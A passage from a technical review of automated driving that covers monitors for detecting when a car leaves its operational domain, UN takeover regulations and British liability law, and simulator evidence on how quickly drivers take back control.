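| Advani and colleagues | 5,119 frames from nuScenes | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for novelty, 0.90 for a monitor using the car's motion and planned path | Recorded drives, but researchers defined failure |
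| Cheng and colleagues, motorway | 75 simulated drives in which cars cut in | Flagged 49% of dangerous frames; 22% of flagged frames were dangerous | Researchers designed the scenario and varied it at random |
| Cheng and colleagues, junction | 132 simulated drives | Flagged 65% of dangerous frames; 71% of flagged frames were dangerous | As above |

AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Novelty scores were almost useless for predicting VAD's failures. They did better with a network that draws lane maps, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on 4,439 frames from the OpenLane-V2 dataset, so their usefulness depends on the task.

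A high overall score can also be misleading. One of Advani and colleagues' monitors scored 0.92 at predicting when VAD would head in the wrong direction. But most such errors occur in turns, and the monitor had largely learned to tell turns from straight driving. When tested only on sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

The best result for recognising ODD elements, 73%, came from splitting the task into five sets of detailed instructions. With a plain list of elements, one of the leading models recognised only 40%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car to rely on alone, but useful for checking a route in advance. The four models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

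Cheng and colleagues' monitor detected all 25 motorway collisions but, judging by its precision, also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. These times could be enough for automatic braking, but not for a driver who takes 5 seconds to put down a newspaper and touch the wheel.

Tests on conditions that researchers chose cannot show how well a monitor would detect conditions nobody had considered. The same is true of tests with unfamiliar objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains its software on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs, and tests it on images containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. Recorded drives avoid some of this selection, but they contain few rare events.

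### False alarms and missed exits

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a car has to use a single one. For one of nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning outside driving, the detector with the best AUROC did not have the fewest false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines as the share of normal samples that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the abnormal ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set targets for both the detection rate and the false-positive rate before they build a detector.

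Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if true exits are rare. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a car leaves its ODD once in every 100 hours of automated driving, the monitor detects 99% of these exits, and it also raises one false alarm every 10 hours. Over 10,000 hours, there will be:

- 100 true exits, of which the monitor detects 99 and misses 1
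- 1,000 false alarms

If every alarm triggers a takeover request, the share of requests that are false is

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91%

The driver would take over unnecessarily about ten times for every real exit. At one missed exit per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one every day.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more exits. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to one every 100 hours and detection to 90%, the driver would receive 100 false requests and 90 genuine ones over 10,000 hours, so about 53% would be false. Missed exits would rise from 1 to 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how dangerous the missed exits are and how drivers respond to frequent false requests.

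One false alarm every 10 hours is a demanding target. A monitor that checks the scene 20 times a second, as Cheng and colleagues' does, makes 720,000 checks in that time. If every false positive led to a takeover request, only one of those checks could be a false positive, a rate of about 0.00014%. Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds for false positive rates of 1% and 5%. At 1%, a false positive would occur every 5 seconds on average. Requiring several positive checks in a row can help, but when they required three, the number of safe motorway drives with a false alarm fell only from 42 to 39.

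Engineers can ease the trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might make the car slow down or increase its distance from the vehicle ahead, while only a stronger one would trigger a takeover request. A full stop needs even stronger evidence, at least when there is time to gather it, because an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard, as Ünal and colleagues warn.

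False alarms are also much easier to count than missed exits. Each false alarm leaves a record in the car's log, and an engineer can later check that nothing was wrong. A missed exit may leave no record if the car gets through the difficult stretch by luck. A manufacturer that tunes its monitor mainly on logged alarms will therefore tend to reduce the false ones without knowing how many more exits the car misses.

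## How much warning the rules require

When a Level 3 car detects that it is leaving its domain, it must keep driving while the driver gets ready to take over, and regulators set a minimum time for this. The most detailed rules are in UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which came into force in January 2021. United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

The first version of UN R157 capped these systems at 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which gives the car a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment that would leave the warning times unchanged but require the approving authority, at least 30 days before granting approval, to inform the other countries where a system can operate.

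### Conditions for switching on

The system is off whenever the driver starts the engine, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. Even then, it may start only if all of these conditions hold:

- the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over
- the system has passed its self-check and has no failure that affects safety
- the data recorder for automated driving is working
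- the weather and the road allow the system to operate
- the road excludes pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates opposing traffic

If any of these conditions stops being met during the journey, the system must normally issue a takeover request immediately. The list therefore also sets out the minimum reasons for handing back control. A driver who unbuckles the seat belt, or leaves the seat for more than a second, triggers a request even in perfect road and weather conditions.

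Manufacturers declare a top speed for each system based on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect objects. While driving, the system may have to set a lower limit to suit the conditions. A car approved for 130 km/h might drive itself at no more than 90 km/h in rain, if its domain includes rain.

### Checking that the driver is available

The system must monitor whether the driver could respond to a takeover request, using signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of controls that only the driver can reach. Unless it has detected at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a distinctive warning. It must do the same if it can monitor fewer than two signs. If the driver does not react, the system must issue a takeover request after no more than 15 seconds of warning.

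Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the system has confirmed both signs. The system may need 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, and may then warn for another 15 before it issues the takeover request. If the minimum risk manoeuvre begins 10 seconds after that, the car will have covered almost 2 kilometres before it starts to brake. Manufacturers can choose shorter intervals. The system is still driving inside its domain during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if the car leaves that domain before the delay ends.

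A person absorbed in a newspaper should pass the availability check just by blinking and turning the pages. The system tests for attention to the road only when the driver takes hold of the wheel to resume driving, so a driver can count as available under the rules for half an hour without looking up.

### Planned events, unplanned events and failures

How early the request must come depends on its cause. For a planned event, it must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. For an unplanned event, or any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must come as soon as the system detects the event or failure.

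The United Nations requires every takeover request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but doesn't define that time in seconds. For an unplanned event, engineers can lengthen this time only by extending the sensors' range, lowering the car's speed or enabling the system to handle the situation for longer.

A request must begin with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and stay stronger until the request ends. If the car is moving, the warning must by then also include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. During the request, the system must not stop the car unless something such as an obstacle makes that necessary, with an exception for a brief warning jolt from the brakes at speeds below 20 km/h.

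If the driver does not take over, the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the request starts. The regulation sets no latest start time. To rouse the driver, the system may very briefly brake harder than the usual limit of 4 metres per second squared. If the manoeuvre involves a lane change, the system should normally wait another 3 seconds before starting the change.

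Severe failures are exempt from the 10-second wait. These include a loss of power, a brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure and the failure of an essential component such as an electronic control unit. A single sensor failure does not count as severe unless something else also makes driving unsafe, so a car that has lost one radar must normally still give the driver the full 10 seconds.

### How far the car travels

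The 10 seconds and the braking limit together determine how far before a planned exit the request must come. If the car holds its speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², it travels

distance = 10*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 4)

with *v* in metres per second. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the first part comes to 361 metres and the braking to 163. The table gives the results for three speeds, each rounded separately.

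| Speed | In 10 seconds | While braking | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

At 130 km/h, the system must therefore issue its request at least half a kilometre before the junction, which is easy with a map. It would need to issue the request earlier if the car braked more gently or changed lanes to the hard shoulder. Slowing down during the wait would allow a later request. If the car slowed evenly from 130 to 80 km/h over the 10 seconds, the total distance would fall from 524 to about 353 metres.

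Sensors cannot always provide that much notice of an unplanned event. Suppose a car at 130 km/h first detects a blocked lane 250 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach the obstruction in 6.9 seconds, before a minimum risk manoeuvre may begin. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, which leaves 87 metres, or 2.4 seconds, to start braking. A driver who is reading a newspaper is unlikely to take over in that time.

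The system therefore has to handle the obstacle without waiting for the driver. United Nations rules require it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blockage in its lane, from any speed at which it operates. The 4 m/s² braking limit applies only to the minimum risk manoeuvre, so the system may brake harder than that for an obstacle. Braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. If the system responds as required, the driver takes over a car that is already slowing or stopped, and still has to find a way around the obstruction.

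Bad weather is harder to handle because the car is still in it after stopping. If rain becomes too heavy for the system while the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the car could travel 524 metres outside its domain before coming to rest, or somewhat less if it slows while waiting for the driver to take over. The system must drive safely throughout that distance. Engineers therefore have to set the rain limit well below the point at which the sensors fail, with an extra margin for any delay in detecting the rain.

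The 10-second rule sets how long the car waits for the driver before it begins to stop. The driver has a time budget of 10 seconds only if the system can keep going for that long. If the system's estimate of its own limit is wrong, the driver may have much less. Whether 10 seconds would be enough also depends on how quickly people take over, which researchers have measured mostly in simulators.

### After the stop

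When a minimum risk manoeuvre ends, the system must switch itself off and leave the hazard lights on. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

These rules assume that somebody in the car can drive it away, although it may have stopped because the driver was ill. Kröger and Brettin, in *Automated vehicles*, note that European and American rules and the main safety standards describe the stopping manoeuvre in some detail but hardly cover how the vehicle then gets back into traffic or to a garage. They add that the least risky stopping place available may still be unsafe.

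### The 2026 rules for all automated driving systems

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of motorway system. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two broader instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which apply to automated driving systems in general. The two share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Under Regulation No. 185, authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each country that wants to apply the global regulation has to bring it into national law through its own procedure.

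Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notification (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object. If no more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). These correspond roughly to Levels 3 and 4. According to AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the state that a minimum risk manoeuvre aims to reach.

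Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain. In April 2026, SAE International proposed guidance on what should happen after a vehicle leaves that domain. In SAE's reading, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an automated driving feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not there is a fallback user.

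A user who takes over must be "suitably engaged", which includes looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) divides this area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough in some situations, while others may require the user to have looked at several. For a driver merging around cones, checking the mirror is clearly relevant. Regulation No. 157 is less demanding on this point, because looking mainly at the road ahead is enough.

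The new rules appear to be less specific than the old ones about the warning itself. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted amendments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The sponsors want signals to continue until the handover is complete and to become stronger if the user is slow to respond, and they want the car to suspend the films and other entertainment it provides during automated driving. Regulation No. 157 already contains versions of all these requirements. The sponsors also object that the new text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, which makes it difficult to measure how much warning the driver has had.

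One of their proposals goes further than Regulation No. 157 by requiring an ADSF-1 feature to stop the vehicle, rather than hand over to an unprepared user, if too little time remains for a safe transition. Under the regulation, a late detection still produces a takeover request, and the minimum risk manoeuvre has to wait 10 seconds unless there is a severe failure. The proposal would reduce the danger of a rushed takeover but would make more cars stop on the road, sometimes where an alert driver could have steered through. A new UN working group is due to start on these and other amendments in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

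### A safety case in place of fixed tests

Much of the vagueness is deliberate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the vehicle forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a safety argument, like the one Loba and colleagues drafted for a truck. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's reading of the draft global regulation, found no quantitative performance requirements, so the draft had no equivalent of the 10-second minimum.

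The general standard is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer documents why its system meets the standard, and an approval authority or another designated assessor reviews the documents. The assessor may also run tests. The draft guidance allows tests inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, and some may be simulations.

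For a handover, the manufacturer would have to show that users can take over safely in the time the system gives them. The European Commission's proposals for the guidance would have manufacturers test a range of people who resemble the expected users, not only engineers. They encourage manufacturers to justify the number of participants with a calculation. For tests of the fallback response, however, the Commission removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from its explanation of what counts as sufficient. A manufacturer and an assessor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a trial with 30 drivers was enough.

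The case for this approach is that one number cannot suit every vehicle. The rules cover everything from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries, and 10 seconds means something different for a car moving slowly in a traffic jam than for a lorry on a motorway. A manufacturer that only has to meet a fixed minimum also has little reason to find out whether the drivers of its vehicles need longer.

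Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the aims but argues that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes after problems appear. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its own regulations. Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to state whether the system was outside its domain and whether it had issued a takeover request, along with the distance driven under automation.

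According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have found a more basic problem in Regulation No. 185: some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

Rules can combine a fixed minimum with a safety case, as Regulation No. 157 already does. It requires the 10-second wait and also requires the manufacturer to show an independent technical service that its system meets the broader safety requirements. A similar minimum in the new rules would give assessors a number to check and still let them ask for more time where drivers need it.

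### China's standard and Britain's law on liability

China's GB 44721-2026 will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate told UN regulators that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside, where it will not obstruct traffic. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, the car must at least stop in its own lane. Regulation No. 157 requires only systems that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes.

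GB 44721, a technical standard for vehicles, specifies what the car must do when the fallback user does not respond. Traffic and civil law determine who pays or faces prosecution after a crash.

The British government currently keeps a list of vehicles that count as self-driving. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car approved under Regulation No. 157 should qualify if its domain includes the United Kingdom, although officials decide case by case. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme to replace the list and sets out when responsibility for the driving passes to the person in the seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge.

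While the system is driving, the Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. After a takeover request, the protection continues for a transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The protection ends when the user takes over or the period runs out. A user who ignores the request can therefore become criminally responsible for a car that is still driving itself to a stop. The user is responsible throughout for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

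Compensation works differently under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Victims do not have to prove first whether the software or the driver made the mistake.

Criminal responsibility depends on when the request began, so a few seconds can decide a case. Regulation No. 157 requires a data recorder before the system may start, and its record of interactions between the system and the driver can help establish that time. If the system never issued a request, no transition period began, and the British user-in-charge keeps the protection even if an attentive driver would have seen the danger and braked.

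## Simulator experiments on how fast drivers take over

UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car may begin to stop by itself. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this in that time comes from driving simulators, where researchers can safely put a stationary car in the path of a driver who is reading. The average takeover time in most of these experiments is a few seconds, but some drivers take far longer.

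### The usual experiment

A participant sits in a mock-up of a car surrounded by screens. The simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, plays a game or does another distracting task. The system then issues a takeover request because something blocks the lane or the automation is about to end, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to first steer or brake.

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, ran a typical takeover experiment with 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. The car drove itself for one minute, at 30 mph on a city road or 60 mph on a motorway, while the driver read aloud from a tablet to the left of the steering wheel. A stationary red car then appeared in the lane, 20 seconds ahead, and the driver received a message and a voice prompt to take over. Each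 driver did this in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Timing stopped when the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or moved a pedal by 10%.

The older drivers took 4.33 seconds on average to start driving manually, and the younger ones 3.61. The older drivers had their eyes, hands and feet back in position after 2.9 seconds, but didn't signal a lane change until 15.7 seconds after the request. Much of that delay was due to snow and fog, which still hid the stationary car from drivers who had taken over.

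Researchers differ on which driver action marks the end of the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the first conscious steering or braking input. Some of the experiments it discusses stop timing earlier, when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button that ends the automation. Results from two laboratories may therefore differ by half a second because of the definition alone.

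Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found no single protocol. Almost all the studies began with a practice drive, which usually included switching between automated and manual driving. Games were the most common distraction. Most researchers made the distracting task compulsory, and some encouraged participants to concentrate on it, for example by asking them to exchange as many emails as possible.

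### What 129 studies found together

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. In one experiment, drivers who only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

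The collection includes some Level 2 experiments and a few conditions without a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues gave every study equal weight, so that a few large experiments would not dominate the result.

One of the three analyses, the within-study analysis, compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as reading from a handheld tablet and doing nothing. Since the researchers kept everything else the same, the difference in mean takeover time shows the effect of that one change. The weakness is that few experiments test the same change, so each comparison rests on 4 to 17 studies.

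The between-study analysis correlated each of 18 features of the experiments with all 520 mean takeover times. Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time before a collision (a correlation of 0.53). But in this kind of analysis, one feature can hide the effect of another. For example, situations that required a complex response seemed to produce faster takeovers than those that required a simple one, probably because the complex situations also tended to be more urgent.

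A linear mixed-effects model separated such overlapping influences. It estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and allowed for some studies producing slower times in general:

ln(mean takeover time) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + study effect + error

Each *x* is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it does not. Because the model uses logarithms, each condition multiplies the takeover time. The coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and *e*^0.231 is 1.26, so holding a device lengthens the takeover time by 26%.

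The model's baseline is an urgent situation with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed device and no other road users to consider. It predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this case.

| Change | Average difference within studies | Model's estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Larger time budget | +1.35 s | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
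| Other traffic | +0.49 s | 2.58 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | 1.95 s without the task |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Not in the model |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |

The 0.49-second figure for traffic comes from five or fewer studies. The estimates for a handheld device differ partly because the model's baseline is an urgent takeover, so all its times are short. At low urgency, the same 26% is 0.9 seconds.

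Several conditions together can make a takeover much slower. For a driver with a tablet in hand, other traffic around and no immediate danger, the coefficients give

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 seconds

This is still a mean, and a crash is more likely to involve an unusually slow driver than an average one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the mean with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times spread around the mean, and found a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the differences between drivers. A designer who sees a higher mean should expect the slowest drivers to be even further behind the average, but can't calculate their exact times from the correlation.

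Published mean takeover times also exclude participants who never respond before the simulated collision, because they have no takeover time to average. The means therefore make drivers' performance look better than it was.

### Later reviews

Soares and colleagues confirmed that drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget. They also found shorter takeover times in simple experiments with basic simulators and no distracting task. They grouped whole experiments by their similarities, so this result does not show whether the simulator, the easier scenario or the lack of a distracting task made drivers faster. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the quality of the simulator made no significant difference.

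Sekadakis and Yannis conducted a meta-analysis of 51 studies, summarised by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. They found that heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. Both effects are plausible, since a driver in traffic has more to check before steering but may also have been paying more attention beforehand. Sekadakis and Yannis also linked shorter times to harsher braking and steering.

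The reviews have not settled the effect of age. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference between younger and older drivers, while Li and colleagues found that older drivers were slower. The choice of distracting task may explain the disagreement. In a companion paper on the same 76 drivers, Li and colleagues compared reading aloud with watching the road. Older drivers took 2.35 seconds when watching and 4.47 seconds when reading, while younger drivers took 2.60 and 3.10 seconds. An earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues, which found no age difference, used a hands-free phone conversation that left drivers free to look at the road.

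Liang and colleagues chose not to calculate another overall average. They conclude that no single takeover time applies to all situations and that a time budget based on the mean would give slower drivers too little time. Newer reviews have therefore made the 2.72-second average less useful as a general figure, but have not produced a better one.

### Takeovers without urgency

Many takeovers on real roads will be planned, for example when the car approaches its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) noticed that researchers had concentrated on emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, they measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure.

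Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers travel at 70 mph along a simulated three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. In one drive they monitored the system, and in another they read a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take over or to switch the automation back on, so each drive had about 12 takeovers. The drivers were told to comply only when they felt safe. There was no obstacle ahead, and the car would have kept driving for as long as the driver waited.

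| Condition | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the system | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time. However, the longest delay came from a driver who was not reading, so the time needed to put down a magazine cannot explain it.

Zhang and colleagues draw on earlier work by Summala, who studied braking in manual driving, to distinguish between how fast a driver can respond and how fast the driver has reason to. A driver with plenty of time may sensibly check the mirrors, adjust the seat and wait for a gap in the traffic before taking over, all of which lengthens the takeover time. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, suggests that the drivers reading a magazine also delayed the handover until they had switched their attention to the road.

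The thesis also describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues that varied how much notice drivers got. Drivers took over in 8.7 seconds on average when the system gave them 30 seconds' notice. In an emergency with 2 seconds' notice, they took 4.3 seconds on average, which was more than 2 seconds too late.

Part of the delay in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment came from the equipment, because timing stopped only when drivers pressed a button on a touchscreen in the centre console to end the automation. Finding the button takes longer than touching the brake, and a driver may have had both hands on the wheel for some time before pressing it. The results are therefore not directly comparable with times to the first steering or braking input in other experiments.

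A delay of 25 seconds in these conditions shows that a system cannot assume a driver will act within 10 seconds of a calm request, though the driver may have been able to respond sooner.

### Estimating the slowest drivers

Designers need to know what share of drivers would take longer than a given time to take over, but most papers report only a mean and a standard deviation. To estimate that share from these two numbers, designers have to assume a shape for the distribution.

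Takeover times have a lower limit, since nobody can respond instantly, and a long tail of slow responses. A log-normal curve has this shape. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. Its two parameters follow from the mean and the standard deviation (SD):

σ² = ln(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2

For the older drivers who were reading aloud in Li and colleagues' experiment, the mean was 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation 1.84. This gives σ = 0.407 and μ = 1.383. To find the share of takeovers longer than 7 seconds, one calculates how far ln 7 lies above the centre of the bell curve:

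(ln 7 − 1.383) ÷ 0.407 ≈ 1.38 standard deviations

About 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For 10 seconds, the point is 2.26 standard deviations from the mean, and about 1% of the curve lies beyond it. The table also gives results for the younger drivers, and results that assume the times themselves follow a bell curve.

| Drivers and assumed curve | Longer than 7 s | Longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
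| Older, log-normal | 8% | 1.2% |
| Older, bell curve | 7% | 0.1% |
| Younger, log-normal | 5% | 0.8% |

The two curves give nearly the same prediction at 7 seconds but differ more than tenfold at 10 seconds. For 10,000 requests to older readers, the log-normal curve predicts about 120 takeovers longer than 10 seconds, and the bell curve predicts about 10. The experiment is too small to show which curve is more accurate, because the 39 older drivers made only 156 takeovers in total, and the log-normal curve predicts that about two of those would take longer than 10 seconds.

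The log-normal curve is the more reasonable assumption because, as Liang and colleagues report, measured takeover times are usually skewed towards long delays. However, it does not account for drivers who have fallen ill or do not hear the request.

A single curve for everyone over 60 may also hide differences within the group. *Should older people be considered a homogeneous group* (2021), a simulator study of 39 older drivers, found that those aged 60 to 69 performed better than those aged 70 and over. Slow takeovers are therefore probably more common among the oldest drivers than the table suggests.

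These drivers had a budget of 20 seconds and might have responded faster with only 7, so the 8% figure does not mean that 8% of them would crash with the shorter budget. A mean is still a poor basis for a time budget, because on the same log-normal curve about 42% of older readers take longer than their group's mean of 4.33 seconds. The 2.72-second figure is even less suitable, because it averages means from very different experiments. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

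### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' collection used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may give them less reason to respond quickly.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the unhurried simulator takeovers on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S, a car with Level 2 automation. None of the drivers was reading, and a safety driver sat beside them. Their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 seconds for the simulator drivers who were monitoring the system. The longest takeover on the road took 15.41 seconds.

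Real danger may have made the drivers on the road faster, but they had also received extra training. They could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk, while the drivers in the simulator had to press a button on the touchscreen.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are good at showing which conditions make drivers slower, even if the exact times are wrong. They support this with a correlation of 0.97 between the times on the road and in the simulator. However, they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and two lists sorted this way will nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation indicates that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it does not show that a condition which slows drivers by a second in the simulator would also do so on the road, because the comparison included only one condition.

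Test fleets provide many more takeover times from real cars, but, as a rule, their drivers are trained to watch the road.

### The first takeover request

Participants in these experiments know that a request is coming. Li and colleagues told participants to take over as soon as they received the request, and that their performance would be assessed. In each drive, the same red car appeared after only a minute. In the companion paper, Li and colleagues explain that longer drives increase the risk of simulator sickness, especially for older people, and that 30 to 60 seconds away from a task may be enough for a person to lose track of it. A minute may be enough for a driver who is reading to lose track of the traffic, but it is too short to reproduce the drowsiness of a long journey or the habits of an owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

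Comparing drivers' first and second takeovers gives the best evidence of how they respond to something new. In Zhang and colleagues' within-study analysis, drivers took over an average of 1.00 second faster the second time. In the few studies that tested predictability, drivers were another 0.54 seconds faster when they could predict the request, for example from the traffic or a regular schedule.

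This effect also distorts the averages, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. If a driver takes 4 seconds the first time and 3 seconds on each of the next three occasions, the mean is 3.25 seconds, which understates the first takeover time by 0.75 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues used frequent requests to reduce the effect of novelty. They then took each driver's median over about 12 takeovers, which one slow response at the start would hardly change, so their results describe drivers who have become used to the request.

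Drivers also resumed control faster as they gained experience in *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study on real roads. Its 20 participants drove through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car whose automation the researchers simulated, and they could do other things while the system appeared to be driving.

A difference of 1 second probably understates the effect of novelty. Most participants had practised switching between automated and manual driving before the first measured takeover, and all of them knew they were in an experiment. A driver who receives a first request on a commute may have had no practice and may not immediately understand what the sound means. But the danger is real, which may make that driver respond faster than someone in a simulator.

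The comparison also combines the novelty of the request with the novelty of the situation. In some experiments the second request came in the same drive, while in others the driver repeated an identical scenario and had already worked out how to avoid the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over, which should make the request familiar. But a few practice takeovers on an empty road would not teach a new owner how to respond to an overturned lorry.

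## Experiments on how well drivers drive after taking over

A driver may start to steer or brake before understanding what is on the road, because part of the response is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready to drive was about the same in every situation tested. Working out which lane is free takes longer, and how long depends on the traffic.

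Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than when they had been driving manually. The review attributes this to their poorer awareness of the situation.

### Measures of takeover quality

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and found no agreed standard. These are some of the most useful:

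| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror and shoulder checks | Eye tracking or video of the driver before a lane change | Whether the driver took in what was there |
| Peak acceleration | Strongest combined effect of braking, speeding up and steering | Whether the situation required it |
| Variation in lane position | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position | Poor control that has not yet made the car drift |
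| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed | Danger to the car behind |
| Crashes | A count | Near misses |

Peak acceleration combines the forward or backward part with the sideways part:

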